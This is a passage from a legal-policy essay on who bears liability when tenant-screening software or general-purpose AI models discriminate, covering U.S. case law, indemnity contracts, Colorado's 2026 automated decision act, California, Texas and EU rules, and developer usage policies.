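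The reviewer also introduces a risk that the automatic system did not have. If she makes exceptions for white applicants and not for similar Black ones, the landlord is vicariously liable under *Meyer v. Holley*, even if it did not know. Written criteria for exceptions and a log of who received them would help. Unless the screening company discloses what lowered a score, she also has to guess whether the cause is something she has already seen in the file or something she has missed.

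## Dividing duties and costs by contract and by statute

A landlord and a screening company can agree in advance who will pay if a refused applicant sues. The agreement may decide which of them bears the loss, but the applicant can still sue either one. Colorado has passed a law that limits these agreements and gives each side its own duties.

### Contract terms

CoreLogic's contracts made AppFolio responsible for verifying the records it bought and WinnResidential responsible for using the reports lawfully. Business software suppliers often cap their liability, commonly at the fees the customer paid in the past year. Some require the customer to indemnify them against third-party claims.

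Suppose a landlord with 30 apartments buys 20 tenant scores a year at $35 each, under a contract with both of these terms. The landlord rejects a voucher holder because of her score, and she sues the landlord and wins $100,000. Evidence at trial shows that the formula ignored her voucher. The landlord can recover at most a year's fees, or $700, from the screening company. If she had also sued the company, the landlord might have had to pay the company's lawyers too.

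The landlord could have foreseen that a cut-off would exclude some good tenants, but not that the formula ignored vouchers, which the company had not disclosed. The landlord could have asked, but a customer paying $700 a year has little power to get an answer, and even less to change a standard contract. A national manager such as WinnResidential, which chose its own settings, can judge the risk it accepts much better.

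Screening companies have a reasonable case for some of these terms. They cannot supervise thousands of landlords, and a company that paid for its customers' mistakes would have to charge careful landlords for the mistakes of careless ones. But this doesn't justify making landlords pay for faults in the formula. If a company sells a million scores a year and loses $2 million in judgments over its formula, it can cover the loss by charging $2 more per score. It can also fix the formula, which landlords cannot do.

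### Recovering money from the other defendant

Without an indemnity, a defendant who pays the whole judgment may ask a court to make the other wrongdoer pay a share, which is called contribution. The FHA does not mention contribution, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling to add it to similar laws. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that owed women back pay for discrimination wanted its unions to share the cost because they had negotiated the unequal wages. The Court held that neither the Equal Pay Act nor Title VII gave the airline a right to contribution.

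Even a written indemnity may fail. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the apartment owner Archstone had settled claims that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people, and it sued its architect to recover its losses. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, held that federal law overrode the claim, because owners who could pass on all their liability under the FHA and the disability laws would have less reason to obey them.

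The Ninth Circuit was more permissive in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), where it let the city enforce contract terms against a contractor over disability law violations at a bus facility. That case did not involve the FHA, and neither case involved screening software. Federal trial courts have mostly rejected claims for contribution or indemnity under the FCRA.

If a court applied the Fourth Circuit's reasoning to tenant screening, a landlord could not make the screening company pay for the landlord's own FHA violation. The company probably could not enforce a landlord's promise to indemnify it for its own violation either. Each would then bear any damages the renter chose to seek and won from it, however small its part in the refusal.

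### Who has duties under Colorado's act

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the House passed the final version of Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate then passed it by 34 to 1. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

The act covers "the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado", alongside jobs, lending, insurance and other fields. It applies to refusals and to materially worse terms, such as a much higher deposit, if they are likely to limit someone's access to a home.

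A screening company that only resells another company's tenant score is also a developer, and so is a firm that substantially modifies a system in a way that brings it under the act. A landlord of any size is a deployer, but building a scoring tool only for its own use does not make it a developer. The act also excludes some makers of general components, which matters mainly for AI model developers.

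The system must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or classifying the applicant. A tenant score that a landlord compares with a cut-off easily meets this test. A plain list of court records probably doesn't. A record filter such as CrimSAFE is probably covered because it classifies offences and flags the applicant, though business groups want the rules to exclude it.

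Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to confirm that tools applying criteria set by people are not covered. He argued that an "if-then" cut-off rule has no discretion. That is true of the software, but the company that chose the offence categories or default settings did exercise discretion. The change would exempt most record filters and leave applicants with no right to human review of the result.

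Crenshaw also objected to a presumption in the October draft of the rules. The state would presume that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. He wrote that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a reviewer may have independently reached the same conclusion as the software. But the landlord can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. It makes sense to ask the landlord for this evidence, because no other party is likely to have it.

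The draft also counts a consistently applied hard cut-off as grounds for rebuttal. This is sensible if the cut-off is on something other than the software's output, such as a minimum income the applicant did not meet. If the provision also covered cut-offs on the tenant score itself, landlords who refuse people automatically could escape the act more easily than those who have someone read the file.

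### What the screening company must tell the landlord

The developer must give each deployer documentation that describes:

- the system's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows;
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- how to use and monitor it and how to review its output;
- the information the landlord needs for its own notices to applicants.

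The developer must also report significant updates, and both the developer and the landlord must keep records for at least three years. The developer can protect trade secrets, but it must tell the landlord if it has withheld information that the landlord needs for its notices.

This duty is weak because it covers only what is "known". SafeRent did not record applicants' race or whether they had vouchers, so it could have truthfully said that it knew of no disparity. The act does not require a company to test its product, and a company that never tests has fewer known limitations to disclose.

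A landlord may also buy a score through a property management platform, as AppFolio's customers bought CoreLogic's records. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) calls a firm that builds a covered system into its own covered product a "midstream developer". Such a firm would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, so the landlord would at least know whose formula it was using.

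### What the landlord must tell the applicant

Before using the software, the landlord must notify applicants that it will do so. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough.

If the landlord refuses an applicant, it has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The notice must explain how the applicant can find out the product's name, its developer and the sources of their data, and how they can exercise their rights. The landlord only has to provide details it receives from the developer.

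The statute doesn't require the landlord to give reasons for the refusal, but the August draft would require the landlord to state the principal reasons, including any risk score among them. For example, a landlord that charged a renter a double deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage would have to disclose that score. Citing "internal standards" would not suffice, and a landlord that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would violate the act, even if the formula was secret.

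However, the August draft has an exception that could remove most of this benefit in tenant screening. A landlord that has to send an FCRA notice could comply by adding the instructions and the explanation of rights to that notice and sending it within 30 days, without describing the software's role or the principal reasons. Refusals based on a screening company's report normally require an FCRA notice, so the applicants who most need the reasons might never receive them. The draft's rental example concerns a landlord that relied on information from the applicant and sent no FCRA notice.

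The exception may exist because landlords could challenge a broader state duty under the FCRA, which bars states from adding requirements on the subject of its adverse action notice. The state may still be able to require more information about the software itself, but a court would have to decide whether that information falls within the subject of the federal notice.

### Correction and human review

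A refused applicant can ask for their personal data and correct anything inaccurate, but cannot demand a correction of a score or prediction. According to Crenshaw, the October draft treats a final score as personal data that the landlord must disclose on request. That would give applicants in Colorado a right they do not have under the FCRA. The Chamber wants landlords to disclose only the categories of data behind the score, because people could use scores to work out the formula. A company that receives thousands of scores could do this more easily than a renter who receives one.

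Both drafts also require landlords to name their data sources, including data brokers and courts. The Third Circuit left open whether a screening company must name its data suppliers under the FCRA, and Colorado's rule would answer a similar question for landlords. The Chamber says tracing every source is infeasible and wants landlords to name only the categories. But a category such as "public records" would not have helped Kevin Kelly learn who mislabelled his inspection tag. As a fallback, the Chamber proposes that landlords name only the company that supplied them directly. That is easier to defend for a landlord with a few apartments, and the screening company could then trace the rest.

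The applicant can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it;
- consider the primary evidence, such as references or court records;
- know the main factors behind the output;
- not default to the software's answer.

Mary Louis would probably have qualified for such a review, and Metropolitan's reply that it could not override the screening result would have been hard to defend. Staff who approve every recommendation without reading the file would not meet the standard either. But the act does not require the landlord to keep the apartment empty while it sends the notice or conducts the review, so the landlord may let the apartment to someone else and then say that it is no longer commercially reasonable to reconsider the applicant.

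### Who pays when software discriminates

The notice and documentation duties are separate from liability for discrimination. A renter can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the act states that both developers and deployers may be liable. The court must divide fault between them "based on their relative fault for the violation".

The act doesn't explain how to measure fault, and measuring it is difficult because disparate impact liability requires neither intent nor carelessness. A court would have to ask who wrote the rule, who could have discovered its effect and who could have changed it.

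It is also unclear whether the act makes it easier to sue a screening company. A renter could argue that the company is liable whenever its software materially influenced the refusal, which is easier to prove than the proximate cause Arroyo had to show. The company would reply that the act creates no new right to sue, so the renter must still prove everything the older law requires.

A developer is not liable if a landlord uses its system in a way the developer did not intend, document, advertise, configure or contract for. On the most natural reading, the developer loses this protection if it approved the use in any one of these ways. A company that sold a score for setting deposits would not be liable if a landlord used it to reject applicants. If the company had advertised the score for "lease decisions", it could not avoid liability by putting a contrary term in its contract.

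The act also voids some indemnity terms. Neither a landlord nor a screening company can agree to cover damages owed for the other's part in discrimination. There is an exception for a developer that provided the required documentation and whose customer used the system outside its purpose. Either side can still buy insurance. The ban applies to Colorado's discrimination laws, so whether an indemnity for damages under the federal FHA is enforceable would depend on how courts apply cases like *Niles Bolton*.

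### One judgment under three rules

Suppose a renter wins $100,000 because a tenant score did not account for her voucher and the landlord refused to consider her references. The court finds the screening company 70% at fault and the landlord 30%. In the first row of the table, each defendant is liable to her for the whole amount, but the landlord has agreed to indemnify the company. In the last row, each is also liable for the whole amount, but neither can recover from the other.

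| Rule | If both can pay | If the landlord has only $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity from the landlord | Landlord bears $100,000, company nothing | Renter receives $100,000; landlord bears $10,000, company $90,000 |
| Relative fault | Company pays $70,000, landlord $30,000 | Renter receives $80,000; company pays $70,000, landlord $10,000 |
| Each liable for the whole | Renter chooses whom to collect from, and one of them could pay all $100,000 | Renter receives $100,000; company pays $90,000 to $100,000 |

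The indemnity reverses the court's allocation of fault and gives the company less reason to fix its formula. Dividing damages by relative fault gives each defendant a reason to fix its own mistakes, but the renter loses $20,000 if the landlord cannot pay its share. Making each defendant liable for the whole amount protects the renter best, but the landlord could have to pay $100,000 for 30% of the fault.

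Relative fault also makes it riskier to sue only one defendant. If a renter with $100,000 in damages sues the landlord alone and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the absent screening company, she might receive only $30,000. Arroyo sued CoreLogic after WinnResidential had settled, and under relative fault a similar plaintiff could collect only CoreLogic's share. The act lets parties bring in other defendants under the usual court rules, which helps if the renter can identify the screening company in time.

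Under Colorado's act, one defendant can be liable for the whole amount only where existing law permits it. In injury cases, defendants in Colorado generally pay only their own shares unless they deliberately acted together, so most renters should expect a judgment to be divided among the defendants.

### Enforcement, and the act Colorado repealed

Only the Attorney General can enforce the notice, documentation and review duties. Until 2030, he must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing if he considers a fix possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that budget, the state is unlikely to check many landlords' notices.

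The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, also left enforcement to the Attorney General but had no rules on dividing liability or on indemnity. Instead, it would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The new act omits that duty, mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

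Under the 2024 act, a screening company that never checked its score for a disparity would have had to explain why that was reasonable. Now it has to disclose what it knows, and it might pay a share of the damages if a renter sues and wins. The companies had reason to dislike the old duty, because "reasonable care" is vague and assessments cost money. Colorado officials also had doubts. In its complaint against the act, xAI (2026), the developer of the language model Grok, quotes Attorney General Phil Weiser calling the act "really problematic". But the change shifts much of the burden to refused renters, few of whom have the evidence or the money to prove disparate impact.

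Colorado delayed the 2024 act until June 2026 and replaced it that May, before it took effect. In April, xAI had brought six constitutional claims against the act, including one under the First Amendment (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the act violated equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026).

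On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold and gave xAI 28 days to request an injunction after the state adopts final rules for the 2024 act or its replacement. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) ties the pause in enforcement to the court's ruling on that request, so enforcement might not begin when the act takes effect. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) still described enforcement as suspended. The new act omits the duty at the centre of xAI's complaint, so xAI would need to revise its claims substantially.

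The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that date. The Attorney General must adopt rules by then. He published a draft in August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. At the hearing, business groups asked for more time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*), while the privacy group EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw reports that the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

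The federal government may yet try to override the act. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House proposed a legislative framework in March 2026. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a July proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. None of these cancels a state statute by itself, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

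### California, Texas and the European Union

Other governments have divided these duties differently, and some barely reach tenant screening.

| Law | Private rentals | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Covered | Documentation from developers; notices, correction and human review from deployers | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Covered for larger businesses whose software substantially replaces human decisions | Detailed notice before use; opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
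| Texas | Covered by a general ban | No developing or using AI with intent to discriminate | 1 January 2026 |
| EU | Not named as high-risk; some tenant scores may be covered | Testing and documentation from providers; oversight and monitoring from deployers | 2 December 2027 |

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to businesses with about $28 million in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A landlord with 30 apartments would normally be exempt.

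California's rules do not apply to a large landlord if a person who understands the software's output reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision. The rules therefore cover a landlord that emails refusals automatically or whose staff approve recommendations without reading them, but not one whose trained reviewer reads each file. Colorado's act could cover all three landlords, because a score can influence even a careful reviewer.

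California gives covered renters more choice by letting them opt out of an automated decision before the landlord makes it, unless the landlord offers a human appeal instead. An opt-out is more useful than a review 30 days later, when the apartment is gone. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the consumer report use that the FCRA already regulates, so landlords could argue that the rules do not apply to an ordinary screening report.

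The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected group, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, after giving the violator 60 days to fix the problem. A screening company that knowingly built racial bias into its formula would violate the act, but one that carelessly left vouchers out of its formula would not. Texas renters could still bring a claim under the federal FHA in the second case.

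The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list does not name private tenant screening. The closest entry covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, and the Act's explanatory recitals mention housing as one of the things credit scores affect. A tenant score that predicts whether someone will pay the rent might therefore count as high-risk, while a filter for criminal records probably would not. The list separately covers AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, which can include housing assistance.

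If a tenant score is high-risk, Article 26 requires the landlord to use the system as instructed, assign trained people with authority to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is being used. The landlord must also ensure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The company that supplies the score must manage risks, check its data for bias and document the system before selling it, which is closer to Colorado's repealed act than to its current one. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027.

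In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. The EU's data protection regulation restricts such decisions. By that reasoning, a screening company could be responsible for a tenant score even though the landlord was free to ignore it. The Second Circuit, by contrast, treated the landlord's freedom to decide as a reason to rule for CoreLogic.

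## What follows for general-purpose AI models

SafeRent wrote its own scoring formula. A new screening company could instead use another firm's large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions on almost any subject, and tell it in plain English how to assess an applicant. The firm that trained the model is then involved in any refusal, along with the screening company and the landlord, but it may not know that its model is being used to screen tenants.

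### Three roles

The model developer trains a general-purpose model and lets others use it, either through its own chatbot or by charging other firms to send requests to it. The product builder adapts the model to a particular job by writing its instructions, connecting it to records and deciding what form its answers take. The builder may also fine-tune the model by training it further on the builder's own examples. The landlord uses the product to decide on applicants. Under the newer laws, the landlord is the deployer, and either of the other two firms may be a developer.

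Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, counts four roles because he separates firms that fine-tune a model from firms that only integrate it into a product. The difference matters in tenant screening because fine-tuning a model on the files of past tenants changes what it has learned, in ways the original developer has never seen, while writing instructions for it leaves the model itself unchanged.

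One firm can hold two roles. A national property manager whose programmers build a scoring tool on another company's model is both builder and landlord, and a model developer that sells a finished leasing product is both developer and builder. Even a landlord with three apartments who types "rank these applicants" into a chatbot becomes a builder of sorts, because that prompt is the only part of the system designed for screening tenants.

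### A landlord with a chatbot

Suppose a landlord with one apartment for rent receives 30 applications. She pastes them into a chatbot, along with payslips and references, and asks it to rank the applicants by who would make the best tenant. She interviews the top three and rejects the rest.

The chatbot might confuse two applicants with the same surname or misread a payslip, and only the landlord can check the facts, because only she has the originals. The FCRA's accuracy duty probably does not apply, since it covers firms that assemble or evaluate information to supply reports on consumers, and a general chatbot has no such purpose. If the landlord used no screening report, she also does not have to send the 27 refused applicants an adverse action notice. If she had pasted in a report she bought, she would owe them a notice naming the screening company, but the notice would not have to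 name the chatbot.

If she asks the chatbot why it ranked someone 17th, it will give a fluent answer, but that answer is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the ranking. The developer could not explain the ranking much better, because a language model does not contain a set number of points for an unpaid phone bill, as a scoring formula may.

She did set a rule by asking for the "best tenant", but it was vague and left the criteria to whatever the model had learned in training. WinnResidential, by contrast, had to decide how many years back each type of offence would count in CrimSAFE. If she had asked which applicants earned less than three times the rent, the rule would have been hers and the chatbot would only have done the arithmetic.

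The landlord is the natural defendant under the FHA because the ranking is her practice. A plaintiff suing the model developer would have to show the direct relation between the developer's conduct and the harm that the Second Circuit required of Arroyo. That would be difficult, because the landlord chose the purpose, wrote the instruction and refused the applicants.

### A screening company with a rented model

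Suppose a screening company collects an applicant's credit file, eviction records and references, and sends them to a rented model with a page of instructions. The model returns a number from 0 to 100, which the company sells as a tenant score. The landlord accepts anyone who scores 60 or more.

A screening company that uses a general-purpose model still has to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. AppFolio could not rely on a supplier that disclaimed its own data, and a model developer's warning that outputs may be wrong would not be a defence either. A model can also introduce errors into correct records, for example by summarising a dismissed eviction case as a judgment. The company therefore has to check both that the records belong to the applicant and that the model's output matches them.

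Unlike the landlord with a chatbot, the company can explain a score fairly well by changing one fact at a time. If removing an unpaid phone bill from the file raises the score from 56 to 63, the bill lowered the score by seven points and is probably why the applicant lost the apartment. Each fact tested takes one extra request to the model.

Three parties shaped the rule. The company wrote the instructions, the landlord chose the cut-off, and the developer's training determined how the model interprets a phrase such as "signs of instability" in a file. The company is best placed to test for disparate impact because it has thousands of real applicants, but its tests can go out of date even if it changes nothing.

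For example, suppose group A's scores average 70 and group B's average 62, and about two-thirds of each group score within ten points of its average. With a cut-off of 60, the landlord accepts about 84% of group A and 58% of group B. The developer then replaces the model with a newer version that gives lower scores to applicants with short rental histories, and group B's average falls to 59. The landlord now accepts 46% of group B. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though no one has changed the instructions or the cut-off.

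### A model developer with a leasing agent

In the third case, the model developer sells landlords an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The agent answers enquiries, books viewings, collects documents, orders a background check and recommends whether to accept the applicant.

Here the developer is both supplier and builder, so it cannot shift blame to another company in either role. It wrote the agent's instructions, can test the agent on its customers' applicants, and advertised it for leasing. Most of the renters' arguments against SafeRent would apply. If the agent gathers court records and supplies them to landlords, the developer probably also takes on a screening company's duty of accuracy.

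A landlord might achieve the same result by telling a general office agent to handle the leasing. The steps could be identical to those of the leasing agent, but the developer has advertised the product for general use, so its position is closer to that of the chatbot's developer. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits users of ChatGPT Agent from making automated decisions about housing or credit without human involvement.

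| Question | Chatbot | Score on a rented model | Developer's leasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks accuracy? | The landlord alone | The screening company | The developer, for any records it supplies; the landlord for the rest |
| Who can explain the result? | Nobody reliably | The screening company, by changing one fact at a time | The developer, in the same way |
| Who set the rule? | The landlord, in one vague sentence | The company and the landlord, with gaps that the model fills | The developer, within the landlord's settings |
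| Who could test for disparate impact? | Nobody, on real applicants | The screening company | The developer |
| What was the intended use? | Almost anything, on conditions | Any use for the model; tenant screening for the score | Leasing |

### What model developers require

The large model developers have foreseen housing decisions, and their usage policies set conditions on them.

| Developer | What the policy restricts | What a person must do | Must the applicant know? |
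|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on someone's rights, in housing and other areas | Supervise | Not part of this rule |
| OpenAI | Automating high-stakes actions in housing and other areas | Review | Not part of this rule |
| Anthropic | Approving, denying or ranking rental applications, and other listed decisions | Meaningfully review, with relevant training or experience and power to change the result | Yes, that AI produced the recommendation |

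Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* requires the least, since a landlord whose staff approved all 400 of the software's recommendations could still claim that they had supervised it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require human review but don't describe it. They also prohibit evaluating people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through profiling. A tenant score built from payment history might or might not fall under that ban.

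Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision, and applicants must be told that AI was involved, though not necessarily which model. The landlord with the chatbot would have to review the ranking properly and tell all 30 applicants that AI was used. The policy waives human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for accepting a tenant. This makes sense because accepting one applicant usually means refusing the others.

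Anthropic's current requirements are stricter than its earlier position because they apply to anyone who uses the products for a listed recommendation. Its *Usage Policy Update* had explained that the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A screening company that sold scores to landlords could have argued that those requirements did not apply to it.

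Two of Anthropic's exclusions matter for landlords. The first covers applying a fixed rule without the model judging the person. It would cover a filter that enforces the landlord's own income threshold, but not a request to pick the "best tenant". The second covers internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation, and it is easy to abuse. A landlord who reads only the summaries of 30 files depends on what the model included, and a summary that omits a housing voucher can do as much damage as a score that ignores it.

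An applicant probably cannot enforce these policies, because they are terms between the developer and its customer. Anthropic says it may warn users, or limit, suspend or end their access. It can monitor requests to its model, but it will seldom know whether a trained person in a leasing office read the file.

A developer might still cite its policy in court to show that the landlord misused the model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point to a product liability rule that counts against this defence. Under that rule, a warning does not replace a safer design if the maker could reasonably have removed the risk. But it is hard to say what the safer design would be. A model that refused every request to compare rental applications would also refuse a landlord who intends to read each file herself.

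### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system and sets separate duties for each. The model is the trained program, and the system is a product built from it, such as a chatbot or a tenant-scoring tool.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The developer must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of its training data. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models that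 pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

A screening company would learn something from this documentation, but probably not how the model treats tenants with housing subsidies, because the developer has to describe a general-purpose model in general terms.

A company that builds a score and sells it under its own name is normally its "provider", the firm that must test and document a high-risk system. But according to *Article 25*, an official European Commission copy of the text as amended in July 2026, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original provider no longer has that role for the changed system.

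A small European landlord who used a chatbot to rank 30 applicants might become the provider of a high-risk system if the ranking counts as evaluating their creditworthiness, which remains uncertain for private rentals. She could hardly carry out the testing required of a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern.

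The original provider normally has to help the new one. Since the July amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms does not help if the advertising or examples promote those uses. Under the draft, human involvement is also irrelevant to a system's purpose, so requiring human review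 would not count as excluding a use. By that reasoning, a developer whose policy allows credit scoring with human review has accepted credit scoring as an intended use. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version would not bind courts.

A builder also cannot avoid its duties by splitting its product into parts that each look harmless. If one model summarises the file, a second rates the summary and a third drafts the refusal, the European Commission would judge them as a single system. Buying the score from another firm makes no difference either, as Mondaq's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that the draft covers credit scoring models supplied by a third party.

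Fine-tuning might also make the builder the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not settle this, and describes a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. A screening company would fall far below it. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion words, and the company fine-tunes it with ten passes over 100,000 tenant files of 3,000 words each. That is 3 billion words, so fine-tuning uses roughly one five-thousandth of the original computing power. The company would therefore be responsible for its score but not for the underlying model.

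Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A company that downloads a free general-purpose model to build a high-risk system would therefore need a written agreement with a developer that may have no reason to negotiate one.

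### What Colorado excludes

Colorado's act defines a developer to include anyone who makes a component designed, marketed, documented or contracted for use in a covered decision system. It excludes a supplier whose component ends up in such a system without the supplier's "actual knowledge". It also excludes the maker of a system if an unaffiliated firm modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use.

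In the second case, a model developer that sells general access and does not know about the tenant score is not a developer under the act. If the screening company describes the product to the developer's sales staff and signs a contract for that purpose, the developer probably is one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the knowledge exclusion as covering both whole systems and components, but the statute mentions only components.

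If the model developer is covered, its duty to report significant updates expressly includes changes to a model's parameters. This duty would help with the new version that lowered group B's scores, but only if the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the change was likely to matter for the product's intended use.

A separate exclusion covers a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a decision about housing or another covered field, and if its acceptable use policy prohibits such use. The exclusion would not protect the landlord who pastes in applications, because she intends that use. It may not cover the large developers' chatbots either, because the OpenAI and Anthropic policies allow housing decisions with human review.

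That might matter little for documentation, which a developer owes only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for. It could matter more in a discrimination case, where a developer can be liable only for uses it intended, documented or otherwise approved. A renter could argue that a policy setting conditions for ranking rental applications documents that use. If so, the developer would be more exposed to liability when a landlord follows the policy than when she ignores it, because a landlord who skips the review the policy requires is outside the documented use.

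The act also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion clearly does not cover scores, but it does cover summaries, unless they contain a recommendation or inference that influences the outcome. An AI leasing agent that only schedules viewings is also exempt, as long as its replies do not materially influence who gets access to a home.

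### Testing a model for discrimination

Auditors often test a language model by giving it pairs of files that differ in one detail, as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for scoring formulas. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 rental applications and submits each twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. The model accepts 620 of the applications with group A names and 590 of those with group B names.

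Although the gap is only three percentage points, it would be very unlikely if the name made no difference. The model gave both versions the same answer in 950 pairs. In the other 50, it accepted only the group A version 40 times and only the group B version 10 times. Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some reversals are expected, but they should go about equally in both directions. If the name made no difference, the chance of 40 or more of the 50 favouring group A would be about 1 in 84,000.

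The test takes 2,000 requests, which would cost $60 at three cents each. A model developer could run it on every new version. A screening company could do the same using its own instructions, which would make the results more relevant to its product.

However, this kind of test shows only whether the model reacts to the name. It would have missed the disparate impact of the earlier formula that counted old medical debts. To find such an impact, a tester needs a realistic pool of applicants and records of who later paid the rent, and a model developer normally has neither.

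A company that runs these tests may also keep the results private, as Workday has done. A duty to test would help renters much more if the company also had to disclose the results to the landlord or a regulator.

### The case for putting duties on the model developer

The argument for making the model developer responsible has four premises:

1. The developer knows things about the model that nobody else can find out, such as what it learned from and how the next version will differ.
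2. The developer can test once on behalf of everyone. If a thorough set of housing tests costs $200,000, 400 screening companies running their own would spend $80 million.
3. Builders and landlords often cannot get this information or a better model by bargaining.
4. A duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

The main objection is to the second premise. A score's effect depends on the builder's instructions, the records the builder sends and the landlord's cut-off. A developer's test of one set of instructions may reveal little about how the model behaves under another, so the 400 companies would still have to test their own products.

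Developers can still do part of the testing. They can foresee that their models may be used in housing, since they list it in their own policies. They could test how a model responds to names, disability or children under typical screening instructions, publish the results, and leave the rest to the builder. This is a good argument for requiring developers to test how a model treats individual applicants, but not for holding them responsible for every disparity in a product they have never seen.

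The third premise is true of small landlords, but a large screening company can choose among several model developers and require information about updates in its contract.

### The case for putting duties on the landlord

The argument for holding the landlord accountable for refusing an applicant is that people should answer for what they control. The landlord decides whether to use AI for screening, picks the cut-off or writes the instruction, and can accept any applicant whatever the software recommends.

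The usual objection is that a landlord can't exercise control without information, which was Metropolitan's difficulty with Mary Louis's score.

Defenders of the landlord's duty can reply that nobody has to rely on a ranking they cannot assess. The landlord could read the files, or use the software only to organise them. This reply is convincing against the landlord who used a chatbot, a general tool not sold for tenant screening. It is less fair to a landlord who bought a product advertised for that purpose and followed the instructions.

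### The case for dividing duties by choice

A third approach gives each firm responsibility for the choices it makes:

1. A refusal results from several choices, including how to train the model, which records to collect, what instructions to write, where to set the cut-off and whether to read the file.
2. It is usually possible to find out which firm made each choice.
3. That firm can change the choice, and often only that firm has the evidence of why it made it.
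4. Each firm should therefore answer for its own choices, and a firm that holds two roles should answer for both.

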